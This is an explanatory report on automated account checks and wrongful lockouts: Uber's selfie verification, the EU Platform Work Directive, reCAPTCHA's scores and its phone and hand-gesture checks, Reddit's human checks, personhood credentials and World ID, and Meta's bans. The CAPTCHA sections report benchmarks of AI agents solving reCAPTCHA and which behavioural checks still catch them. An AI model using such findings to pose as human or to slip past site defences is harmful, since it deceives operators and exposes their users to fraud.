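In October 2021, Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination (the British counterpart of disparate impact), harassment and victimisation. Uber maintained that the software had played no part in his problems, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*, and asked the employment tribunal to throw out the claim. Moss (2024) reports in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim* that the judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023.

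Even the facts of the check were hard to establish. Manjang applied three times to amend his claim as Uber Eats revealed more about how it verified identities, according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*. The company said that humans took part in its checks, but Manjang argued that none had taken part in his.

The two sides settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, and Manjang got his account back. They settled eight months before the final hearing, so the tribunal never tested whether the software was racially biased, as the law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) points out. The case took two and a half years to reach a settlement, and Manjang had funding from Britain's equality regulator and the ADCU that most couriers don't have.

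In 2021, another British union had made the much broader accusation that Uber's system was five times more likely to make darker-skinned workers lose their jobs, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021). The union alleged this in a legal dispute, and Manjang's settlement did not establish whether it was true.

### Why a platform suspends first

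Uber has good reasons to check drivers and to act quickly. Someone who passes the background checks can lend the account to someone who would have failed them, leaving passengers alone in a car with an unvetted driver. Drivers who fraudulently accept trips they don't intend to complete also take work from other drivers and leave passengers waiting.

These harms can justify a short suspension on fairly weak evidence. Suppose a fraudulent driver costs passengers and other drivers €1,000 a day, while a one-day suspension costs an honest driver €150. Counting both losses, the platform should suspend anyone with more than about a 13% chance of being a fraudster. Permanent deactivation needs stronger evidence. If it costs an honest driver €10,000, and leaving a fraudster on the app costs everyone else €5,000 before the platform gets better evidence, the threshold is 67%. A driver with a 30% chance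 of being a fraudster should then lose a day's work but keep the account, provided somebody actually reviews the case within a day.

There is little evidence on how often platforms deactivate workers by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, said they were later cleared. The survey may have missed people who left platform work after losing their accounts for good, so the true share of deactivations that platforms reversed may be lower. The share that were wrong could still be higher, because some innocent people never appeal, or appeal and lose.

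### What the Platform Work Directive changes

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes it easier for workers to claim employee status, but its rules on algorithms also protect people who really are self-employed. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and may not process data on their emotional or psychological state.

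A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks. The people overseeing the system need the competence, training and authority to overrule it. The three drivers who won in Amsterdam got no specific reasons, and the court could not tell what the people who reviewed their cases were qualified to do.

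The rule also covers temporary suspensions, so a platform that detects a possible impostor overnight needs someone on duty to block the account. For a company of Uber's size this is mainly a staffing cost, though a small delivery firm may find it harder. A tired employee could also approve every flag without reading it, and the decisions would still be attributed to a person.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget hataridőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of it, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had not published a draft by late September. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion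 to weaken existing labour laws.

The delay matters because a directive generally gives a worker no rights against a private company until her country passes a law to implement it. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. A driver in Berlin who loses her account now still has to rely on the GDPR, as the four drivers in Amsterdam did. The directive does not cover British couriers like Manjang.

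## Google's reCAPTCHA: from picture puzzles to phone and camera checks

Many websites check whether a user is a person, most commonly with Google's reCAPTCHA. This differs from Uber's selfie check, which is used to check whether the right person is using an account. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Since 2007 reCAPTCHA has moved from distorted words to picture grids, a checkbox and a hidden score, and Google is now trying out checks that need a smartphone or a webcam. Someone who fails may be unable to register, log in or pay, usually without learning why.

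### Cheap for people, expensive for software

In 1997, programs were submitting web addresses in bulk to the search engine AltaVista to get them into its index. AltaVista put an image of distorted characters on the submission page and accepted an address only from visitors who typed them correctly. Spam fell by 95%, according to United Nations University. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name CAPTCHA in 2000, as a rough acronym of "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

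*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes CAPTCHA's premise as economic. The test takes about ten seconds for someone registering one account, but registering 100,000 fake accounts would take 278 hours of work if software can't supply the answers. The test can therefore be useful without being unbreakable, as long as an answer costs more than a fake account is worth. Its inventors also pointed out that anyone who broke it would have contributed to artificial intelligence.

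reCAPTCHA began in 2007 as a Carnegie Mellon spin-off that used people's answers to digitise books. Google bought it in 2009. As software got better at reading, designers distorted the text further, until people struggled with it too. United Nations University cites research in which people failed 8.66% of text tests at the first attempt, and nearly 30% when capital letters mattered.

Picture grids came next. Some show nine separate photos and ask for every one with a bus. Others cut a single photo into 16 squares and ask for every square with a motorcycle, and it can be unclear whether the rider counts. According to Sivakorn and Gottlieb's *Robot Visions* (2026), reCAPTCHA tolerates some differences in how people answer, which helps software as well as people.

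### The checkbox and the hidden score

In December 2014 Google replaced the puzzle, for many visitors, with a box labelled "I'm not a robot". A program can tick the box too, so the result depends mainly on a risk analysis of the visitor. Visitors with a good reputation get a checkmark at once, and the rest get a picture grid.

Version 3, released in October 2018, has no checkbox. It gives the website a score from 0.0 to 1.0, where a high score means the visitor is probably a person, and the website decides what to do with it. Most sites use 0.5 as the threshold, according to Rijo. Below that, a site might block the visitor, hold an order for review or show a puzzle.

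Several kinds of evidence feed the score:

- **Behaviour:** the path of the cursor, the rhythm of scrolling and typing.
- **Browser and device:** the type of device and the browser's "fingerprint", a combination of settings that can distinguish it from other browsers.
- **Network address:** whether earlier traffic from the same address looked abusive.
- **Cookies:** small files that Google has left in the browser on earlier visits.

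For visitors signed in to Google, the age of the account and past CAPTCHA results can also count. Google doesn't publish the weights, but researchers have tested some of the effects. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, found evidence that the verdict depends heavily on cookies and browser history. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used only browsers with no history and no Google login, and reCAPTCHA consistently gave them puzzles.

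A careful person's browser can look much like a bot's. She deletes her cookies, blocks trackers and connects through a VPN, a service that gives her an address she shares with strangers, some of whom may be spammers. Each precaution removes evidence that she is human, which a newly started bot also lacks. Suppose 90% of bots and 5% of people arrive with an empty browser. A bot is then 18 times as likely as a person to have one, so it makes statistical sense to give such browsers a lower score. But where bots are rare, most empty browsers still belong to people, just as the accurate detector in the earlier base-rate example flagged mostly people.

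The meaning of a score can also change while the threshold stays the same. In May 2026 Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* announced a recalibration of scores in reCAPTCHA's software for iPhone apps and advised customers to review their thresholds if they saw many false positives. A company that missed the note could have started turning away different people without deciding to. Rijo reports that once a site on the free plan passes a million checks in a month, version 3 gives every visitor a score of 0.9 without notifying the site that scoring has stopped.

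French law requires a company to get consent before reading information stored on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. The French data protection authority, CNIL, applied that rule to reCAPTCHA in two 2023 decisions against companies that used the tool. It fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000 in March and the payment company NS Cards France €105,000 in December. Both fines covered other violations too, and the Cityscoot case was mainly about tracking customers' locations. In each case, CNIL objected that reCAPTCHA sent device data to Google for analysis and that the company had not properly informed people or obtained their consent. A website that follows these decisions also needs another way in for visitors who refuse.

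*Dazed & Confused* (2023), a large study of people using reCAPTCHA, concludes that the service's true purpose is to collect tracking cookies for advertising profit. Cookies are important to reCAPTCHA's decision about whether a user is human, which fits that conclusion but also fits Google's explanation that a browser's past activity helps identify bots. Data on how people solve puzzles can't establish Google's motives.

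### How often software passes

Software was solving about 70% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles by 2016. In 2024, Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zürich reached 100%. They also found no significant difference in how many puzzles bots and people had to solve to pass.

General AI agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf, did worse at first than those specialist programs. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which covered 20 types of puzzle, people succeeded 93.3% of the time and the best agent about 40%. Later that year, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reported success rates on reCAPTCHA of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. Roundtable ran only 75 trials, and it sells a rival way of detecting bots, so it benefits when CAPTCHAs look weak. Sivakorn and Gottlieb, who have no such product, ran a larger test in 2026 on real websites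 as well as demonstration pages. Their software passed 463 of 500 sessions, or 92.6%, and half of the successful sessions took less than a minute.

A CAPTCHA is harder to beat when it checks how a visitor solves the puzzle as well as the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated CAPTCHAs with and without this extra check. The best agent passed 90% of the time when only the answer counted, but about 24% when its clicks and drags also had to look right. No agent passed more than 45% of the time under the stricter test. This supports the view in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* (Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy) that machines now match people's answers but reach them by measurably different processes. The advantage may not last, because only four months after *HLL*, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate of up to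 80% on similar tests. Neither that study nor *HLL* used Google's own behavioural checks, which could be stricter or looser.

Spammers can pay commercial services to solve reCAPTCHA puzzles for $1.00 to $2.99 per thousand, Rijo reports, and these services use human workers where their software fails. At the higher price, solving the puzzles for 100,000 fake accounts costs $299. Because the workers are real people, a correct answer doesn't show that the person who gave it is the one opening the account.

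### What the tests cost people

In *Dazed & Confused*, people took an average of 1.85 seconds to tick the checkbox and 10.4 seconds to solve a picture puzzle, and they got 93% of the puzzles right. The study compares the puzzle results with earlier ones of 16 to 26 seconds and 81% accuracy. According to Rijo, the 1,400 people in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs and read between 50% and 84% of the distorted text correctly, while software gets close to 100%. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) repeats an estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA's second version.

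Human mistakes also make the puzzles hard to secure. A visitor who misses a square gets another grid. If one success is enough and the attempts are independent, software that solves 45% of grids has a 95% chance of solving at least one of five. At the error rates above, allowing only one attempt would turn away 7% to 19% of people and still admit the software 45% of the time.

Blind people have a much harder time. A screen reader, which turns the text on a page into speech or braille, can't describe the pictures without giving away the answer, so reCAPTCHA offers an audio test. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021) describes an early version in which users had to identify eight spoken digits over voices speaking backward. Six blind participants completed only 46% of these tests. That is a tiny sample, but research up to 2020 found a similar success rate, about 50%, for audio tests in general, which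 took an average of 51 seconds. People who are both deaf and blind can't use either kind of test.

The hidden score may not help blind people either. Someone who navigates by keyboard leaves no cursor path, so the software has less evidence that she is human, and a low score sends her back to the puzzles. In the 2024 survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, screen-reader users still ranked CAPTCHAs as their biggest problem on the web, according to accessibilite.public.lu's *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025). Smashing Magazine notes that this has barely changed in over a decade.

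WebdevUTRGV (2026), a web developer writing on Google's cloud forum, listed barriers that remain after testing with a keyboard and screen reader, including a reliance on colour alone. Site owners can't fix these barriers themselves because reCAPTCHA runs inside a frame that Google controls.

Audio tests aren't secure either. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven widely used ones and found critical security weaknesses and usability problems. It proposes a replacement that uses distorted speech, which people understood at the first attempt and none of the tested AI systems could solve. That is encouraging, but software couldn't read distorted text at first either.

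### Scanning a code with a phone

In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of Fraud Defense, a set of products that also tries to detect AI agents. In the most visible change, described in heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA*, a website can show visitors a QR code to scan with a smartphone when an action looks suspicious, such as a risky order. Google presents the scan as proof that a human is present and a defence against AI agents that take over accounts, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

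To pass the check, an Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, a package of Google software that runs in the background on most Android phones, according to Google's help page. An iPhone needs iOS 15 or later, and those on versions 15.0 to 16.4 also need a reCAPTCHA app. PiunikaWeb found an archived copy of the page from October 2025 with a slightly older minimum version of Play Services, so Google had prepared the check about six months before it announced Fraud Defense.

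Google now describes the phone scan as "an experimental challenge type in Preview" and says people who can't complete it can switch to a picture or audio test. An earlier version of Google's page listed the same phone requirements without calling the scan experimental.

### What an approved phone proves

The help page lists what a phone needs, but it doesn't explain what the phone sends back. The dependence on Play Services suggests device attestation, a cryptographic statement from a phone or computer that its hardware and software are of an approved kind. Apple has offered websites a version of this since 2022. Details differ between companies, but attestation generally works like this:

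1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in a protected chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the phone starts, it records which operating system it has loaded and whether anyone has modified it.
3. A checking service, often run by Google or Apple, sends the phone a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The phone uses the secret key to sign the number together with a report on its hardware and software.
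5. The service verifies the signature and compares the report with its list of approved devices.
6. The website learns whether the device passed.

None of these steps detects a person. A program can operate an approved phone, and somebody who owns 100 approved phones can pass 100 times. A person who has installed a different operating system fails at the fifth step, even though she is holding the phone. Scanning a code adds a physical action, but a fraudster can pay people to scan codes just as he pays them to solve puzzles.

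Attestation can make fake accounts expensive again. Suppose a suitable used phone costs $100 and Google lets each phone approve at most 50 new accounts. Someone who wants 100,000 accounts then needs 2,000 phones, which cost $200,000, compared with $299 for the puzzles. An honest visitor already owns a phone and pays nothing extra.

In this example, the limit on approvals per phone matters more than the cryptography, because without it a single phone could approve all 100,000 accounts. But to enforce the limit, someone has to recognise when the same phone returns, and a record of this could also show which websites its owner visits. Designers can hide some of this information from the websites or from the checking service. Proposals for personhood credentials, which would count people instead of phones, face the same difficulty.

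### A wave at the webcam

In Google's other new check, described in Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*, the browser asks for permission to use the camera and the visitor then performs one or more hand gestures. Google's software extracts "hand landmarks", the coordinates of 21 points on the knuckles, from the video to judge whether a real hand is moving. Google says that it records no sound, never links the video to anyone's identity and deletes it after the check. People who can't perform the gestures can use the picture and audio tests instead.

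McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, reported in July that Google was still testing the gesture check and, citing Tom's Hardware, that testers had already got past it. Google may fix the weakness before release, but for now passing the check is poor evidence that a user is human.

The privacy objection would remain even if the test worked perfectly. A camera pointed at a hand can also capture a face, a room or a document on the desk. Privacy Guides' *Google Wants to Scan Your Hand for its reCAPTCHA* (2026) points out that Google's documentation doesn't mention processing the video on the visitor's own device. The visitor has to trust Google's promise to delete the video. McNeal also finds the promise unclear, because the same page applies Google's general privacy policy to the information it collects.

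| Check | What the visitor does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture or audio test | Selects images or types what she hears | General use |
| Checkbox | Ticks a box | General use |
| Hidden score | Nothing | General use |
| Phone scan | Scans a QR code with an approved phone | Experimental, in Preview |
| Hand gesture | Moves a hand in front of a webcam | Trial |

### Phones without Google's software

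The phone scan drew the strongest protests from people who use Android without Google's software. Some of them run GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, and many chose their system to keep their data from Google. Holwerda (2026) argues in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services* that the requirement turns an ordinary website test into another way of tying people to Google's products. The requirement also causes trouble for people who have no smartphone or one too old to update.

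Websites do have good reason to check their visitors, though. Rijo reports that in one week of June 2026, automated programs made 57.4% of web page requests across the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many sites. Many of these programs are harmless, such as search engines and assistants fetching a page for someone. Others test stolen passwords or open fake accounts by the thousand, and the victims are often the site's other users. A shop that stopped checking would spare a small group some inconvenience but expose its customers to theft.

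People without an approved phone can currently still get through by using the picture or audio challenges. But a fraudster can choose the pictures too, which limits what the phone scan can achieve. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's software passed the picture challenges 92.6% of the time, and they call this kind of fallback the weakest link in the defence. If Google removed the alternatives, the scan would stop more bots, but people without an approved phone would be locked out.

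A website can avoid this choice by reducing the consequences of the weaker test. It could let someone who solves a puzzle open an account immediately but limit how many messages she can send in the first week. It could also accept other evidence, such as a small card payment or a code sent by post. These options take time or money, so a site that loses little when a visitor leaves has little reason to offer them.

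Holwerda wants the law to treat some services, including government identification, payments and popular messaging, as vital infrastructure. Operators would have to publish technical interfaces that let anyone build alternative software for these services. This wouldn't help someone locked out of an online shop, but she can usually buy from another one, whereas she can't choose a different tax office.

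## Reddit's human checks and the idea of a personhood credential

Reddit hosts thousands of discussion forums run by their users. Since March 2026, it has asked for proof that a human is using an account only when the account behaves like software. The simplest proof, touching or glancing at a phone, shows that someone is there but not whether the same person is also behind 500 other accounts. A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without showing which person. It could help solve this problem, but it would also create new ways to shut people out.

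### What sets off the check

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the policy on 25 March 2026. Accounts that run permitted bots have carried an "App" label on their profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit also removes about 100,000 harmful or spam accounts a day, a rate that PPC Land (2026) describes as long-standing. When Reddit suspects automation but isn't sure, it may ask the user to confirm that a person runs the account.

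Reddit looks at how quickly someone writes or posts, along with other account signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Huffman also mentioned AI agents that browse the web, in remarks quoted by Social Media Today. Reddit also plans to use reports from other users, including comments that accuse someone of being a bot.

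An accidental leak about five years ago gives a rough idea of the data Reddit can draw on. In *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026), a former forum moderator describes seeing the spam filter's notes on removed comments. The notes listed the account's age, its score from users' votes, the number of reports against it, its email provider, its internet provider and details of the browser. Reddit may use other signals to decide whom to challenge.

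People can trigger such a system without using any software. Graham and Carlon (2026) point out in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* that people on Reddit also post repetitively by hand. A Slashdot reader gave the example of someone who deletes years of old posts one by one to protect her privacy. PPC Land notes that a moderator who uses a script for routine chores might receive the "App" label even though she writes all her comments herself.

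Huffman said accounts that can't pass "may be restricted", which could mean anything from a posting limit to a locked account. He called the checks rare, but Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, so wrongly challenging one in 10,000 of them would affect about 12,000 people.

Users told Reddit they feared this, and that opponents would report them as bots to silence unpopular views. Press coverage reports these fears, not confirmed cases of Reddit wrongly challenging people. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that mistakes are rare, because people who pass with one touch have little reason to complain, and those who fail may have lost the account they would have used to complain.

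In *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, Hutchinson (July 2026) wrote that Reddit runs its human checks on any account its system identifies as potentially automated. Reddit also reported that people's exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. That figure covers all its spam defences, so it doesn't show how much the human checks contributed.

### A touch on a device

Reddit began its human checks with passkeys and with face recognition on the user's own phone, and was considering World ID, which uses iris scans, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit treats government ID as a last resort for places where the law requires it, such as Britain and Australia.

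A passkey replaces a password. The user's device creates a pair of linked keys for an account, gives Reddit the public one and keeps the private one. To request confirmation, Reddit sends the device a random number. The user provides a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. Reddit then checks the signature with the public key. The fingerprint or face scan stays on the device.

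Reddit therefore learns that something holding the right key approved the request, probably after a person touched or looked at the device, but not who that person was. The device makes a new pair of keys for each account, so one person with one phone can approve 100 accounts while Reddit sees 100 unrelated keys. This protects honest users from tracking, but it also means nobody can count people by counting passkeys. A program can also imitate a device and sign without any touch, unless Reddit demands the kind of device attestation that Google's phone scan seems to use.

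Reddit acknowledges that a passkey offers "no proof of individuality" and shows only that "a human probably did something", in a description quoted by Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

The check still takes a spammer some time, though not much. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found new Reddit accounts on sale for 9.3 cents each in November. If a worker earning $3 an hour needs 30 seconds to approve an account, the check adds 2.5 cents to the account's price.

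A human check also can't show who wrote a post, and Reddit's sitewide rules allow people to post text written by AI. In an unauthorised experiment at the University of Zurich, researchers used invented AI personas to post 1,783 comments in a debate forum. Novaknown points out that those accounts would have passed a human check because each had a researcher behind it.

### One credential for each person

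In a 2024 white paper, Steven Adler and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT and other institutions proposed personhood credentials as a stronger check. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can use it on many websites without revealing who she is, and the websites can't tell that the same person is visiting them.

Tobin South, one of the co-authors, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the idea combines cryptography with something people can do and AI can't, such as turning up at a government office. In one possible design, a woman called Ana would use it like this:

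1. Ana visits the issuer and shows her passport. The issuer checks that she hasn't enrolled before and records that she now has.
2. Her phone picks a long secret number. It scrambles the number into a code that nobody can reverse, and the issuer adds the code to its list of valid credentials.
3. Ana opens an account on a forum. Her phone combines the secret number with the forum's web address to produce a pseudonym, say "7F3K".
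4. The phone sends the forum "7F3K" and a proof that the pseudonym comes from a secret number whose code is on the issuer's list. The proof reveals neither the number nor which code is hers.
5. The forum checks the proof, sees that nobody has used "7F3K" before and opens the account.
6. When Ana logs in again, her phone produces "7F3K" again, and a fresh proof shows that she holds the secret behind it.

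If Ana tries to open a second account, the forum receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. A dating site has a different web address, which produces a different pseudonym, perhaps "Q92M". Even if the two sites compare their lists, they won't discover that both pseudonyms belong to Ana.

The proof in the fourth step is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend holds one in each hand, hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether they were swapped. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so if Ana is right every time, the friend can be confident that the colours differ. But the friend still doesn't know which ball is red. Ana's phone does something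 similar with mathematics, usually in a single message.

The cryptography hides her only among the other people on the list. If the issuer has enrolled 40 people, the forum's operators know she is one of the 40. She can also give herself away by using the same email address on both sites or by writing about her life.

### Scanning irises for World ID

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already runs a system like this. To get its Proof of Human credential, a person looks into an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs the irises. She can later confirm that she is the same person by using an app that compares an image from her phone's camera with an encrypted record from the Orb, according to Nusca (2026) in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*.

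World says it keeps no central database of individuals and can't read the encrypted records. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that people don't have to give the company their photo and that "everything is open source and auditable". Outsiders can inspect published code, but they also need to know that each Orb runs that code and that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

The issuer has to keep some information from each iris scan, or the same person could enrol twice. It must compare each newcomer's scan with those of everyone already enrolled, so the risk of a false match grows as more people enrol. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. With 10 million people enrolled, about 1% of honest newcomers would match somebody. With 100 million enrolled, almost 10% would. The issuer would tell these people that they already have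 a credential, and they would have to prove that they had never enrolled, which is nearly impossible.

World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. That figure doesn't show how many people have had their irises scanned at an Orb. Those who haven't can use a quick phone check called Proof of Presence, or confirm their age or nationality with a government document. A website that accepts any of these as "World ID" may therefore be getting much weaker evidence than an iris scan.

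*World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the money would help expand World ID on Zoom, Tinder and the document-signing service Docusign. In October, World announced that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital, were adopting World ID to combat deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated imitations of people. A blue badge on a Zoom call indicates that a participant is human and is who she claims to be. Confirming who she is goes beyond a personhood credential, which is supposed to reveal nothing about identity.

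Regulators have objected mainly to how the project collects data. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop scanning people there in March 2024, after complaints, some about the scanning of minors. That December, Bavaria's authority ordered it to offer a deletion procedure that complied with EU law. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected without valid consent. Deletion creates a problem for any such system, because someone who has all her iris data erased can enrol again and hold two credentials.

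### Buying and borrowing credentials

Fraudsters can still pay real people to use their credentials. If people rent them out for $20 each, 100,000 fake accounts on one website cost $2 million. In the earlier examples, the same number cost $299 with a puzzle-solving service and $200,000 with used phones. A credential could therefore make mass registration far more expensive, even with an active black market.

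A personhood credential would do less against small-scale manipulation. Novaknown calculates that about 40 cents' worth of upvotes, or 20 votes at 2 cents each, can lift a planted Reddit post into the range that chatbots quote. If renting a credential for one vote cost $1, the campaign would cost about $20, which is still a very small expense for a company advertising a product.

Supporters can reply that someone who rents out her credential for Reddit can't open her own account there, and that issuers can make credentials expire or ask for a new face check. These measures discourage people who value the account but matter less to someone who has never used Reddit and needs the $20. Frequent face checks also bring back the inconvenience a credential was supposed to remove.

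### Issuers and the people they can't enrol

The cryptography protects Ana from websites that try to identify her, but she still has to trust the issuer to enrol her. A government could refuse credentials to dissidents. It could also create 10,000 credentials for people who don't exist and use them for propaganda. Because the proofs hide which credential someone is using, a website couldn't pick out the false ones.

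Nouran Soliman, another co-author of the white paper, acknowledged the danger of giving one entity all the power. South told MIT News that visiting an issuer in person can be difficult or dangerous in some political environments, and that requiring it could stifle free expression. Both want people to have issuers they can trust, and South proposes a variety of issuers that use an open protocol.

This would help a refugee without a passport if, for example, a charity could vouch for her. It would also loosen the limit on accounts. If a website accepts five issuers that don't compare their records, one person can open five accounts. That may be a good tradeoff for a discussion forum, since five accounts do much less damage than 5,000, but an online vote would need a stricter rule.

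### When an optional check becomes necessary

Soliman told MIT News that websites can let people choose whether to use a credential. But each person who adopts one makes everyone without one look more suspicious.

Take the earlier website with 990,000 people and 10,000 bots, and assume that no bot can get a credential:

| People with a credential | People without one | Bots without one | Bots' share of accounts without one |
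|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 99,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |

A website that locks accounts with more than a 5% chance of being bots would leave most people alone at first. Once 90% of people had credentials, it could lock everyone else's accounts under the same threshold, without anyone having announced a compulsory check. Those without credentials would include people who couldn't enrol or were afraid to.

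Reddit's requirements have grown since March, when it said it was not introducing sitewide human verification. In July it began requiring a login for its old design. Cole K (2026), in *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*, describes being shut out and quotes Reddit's explanation that logged-out visits to that version were a significant source of abusive scraping (bulk copying of pages by software). In October, Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only*, reported that Reddit would test a mode that only logged-in users can read, partly to stop AI companies from copying its content.

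On 7 December Reddit announced that it would use a model to estimate which users worldwide are aged 13 to 17 and put them under stricter settings. The model can use an account's age, email and activity (GeekRadar, *Reddit expands teen restrictions worldwide*, 2026). Adults mistaken for teenagers can ask for a correction, but a check covers only the account used to complete it. Many users threatened to leave rather than show government ID (Sanders, *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*, 2026).

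These steps are weak evidence that Reddit will demand proof of humanity from everyone. A login doesn't prove that a person is present, and the age rules respond largely to pressure over child safety. Reddit also says most adults won't have to verify their age. But someone who joined for anonymity now has several separate reasons to expect Reddit to ask for evidence.

### Agents that act for real people

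Human checks treat automation as a sign of abuse, which works badly when an honest person uses an AI agent. A woman with limited hand movement might dictate her replies and let an agent post them. The agent's fast, regular clicks could trigger Reddit's check. She could pass by unlocking her phone, but the agent could trigger the check again the next day. Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation, but if she did, her own words would appear under an "App" label.

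World proposes letting people delegate their proof of personhood to an AI agent. According to EconoTimes, World argues that websites may otherwise block useful agents, and that limits per person will matter more as agents multiply while the number of people stays finite. A ticket seller could allow two tickets per credential, so a buyer with 50 agents would still get only two.

A delegated credential shows that a person authorised an agent. That suits a shop, which mainly needs to know that a real customer will pay and that one customer can't take all the stock. It is less useful to a forum whose members want to talk to each other, because the person who authorised the agent may never have read what it posted. Proof of personhood can't settle how much of a conversation someone can delegate before it stops counting as their own, so Reddit would have to decide that itself.

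A credential would also change what happens after a mistaken ban. PPC Land reports that one Reddit user had lost an Instagram account after the platform wrongly flagged it as automated. She sent in videos of herself, but they didn't restore the account, and she found no human to appeal to. A personhood credential could have let her prove she was a person. But if Instagram had banned her by mistake for some other reason, the same credential could have stopped her from opening a new account, because every attempt would have produced the same pseudonym.

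## Meta's account bans and the European appeals body

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans people for what they post as well as for running fake accounts. Someone accused of fraud or child abuse has to show that she didn't break the rules, often without knowing which post caused the ban. Proving that she is human, which is all that Reddit's checks require, doesn't help her. EU law entitles her to reasons for the ban, an appeal and an outside review, but platforms rarely give the outside reviewers the material the ban was based on.

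### How an account gets banned

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) describes three main ways Meta detects violations. Meta limits how fast an account can post or perform other actions, which catches bots. It compares text, links, images and videos with material it has already removed. AI models evaluate new material and may remove it, reduce its reach or send it to a human reviewer.

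*Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, explains how violations can lead to a ban. Most violations result in no more than a strike, which expires after a year. As strikes accumulate, Facebook stops the user from posting for up to 30 days at a time, and eventually Meta disables the account. Instagram's only intermediate penalty is a ban on live broadcasting, a feature available only to users with more than 1,000 followers. For the most serious violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, Meta can disable an account after a single offence.

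A user can also lose an account without posting anything wrong. Under Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025), the company may act on signals such as liking or saving forbidden content, or belonging to a group it has removed. Under its *Account Integrity* policy, once Meta has disabled one account, it may disable any other account the same person owns. Ströbele Romero's *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026) describes how Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-hire service because they were linked to his banned Facebook account. Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he followed the link to object, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any.

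In the first half of 2025, Meta terminated 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the EU, 92% of them automatically. Many may have been fake, but if just one in 1,000 of the automated terminations was a mistake, about 40,000 people wrongly lost an account.

### Accusations of child sexual exploitation

In 2025 more than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans they considered wrong, and some said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes the case of a 21-year-old Texan, whom it calls Lucia, who wanted to become a lawyer in juvenile justice. Meta never told her which post was the problem, so she could only guess that its software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age for children in a photo of them in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

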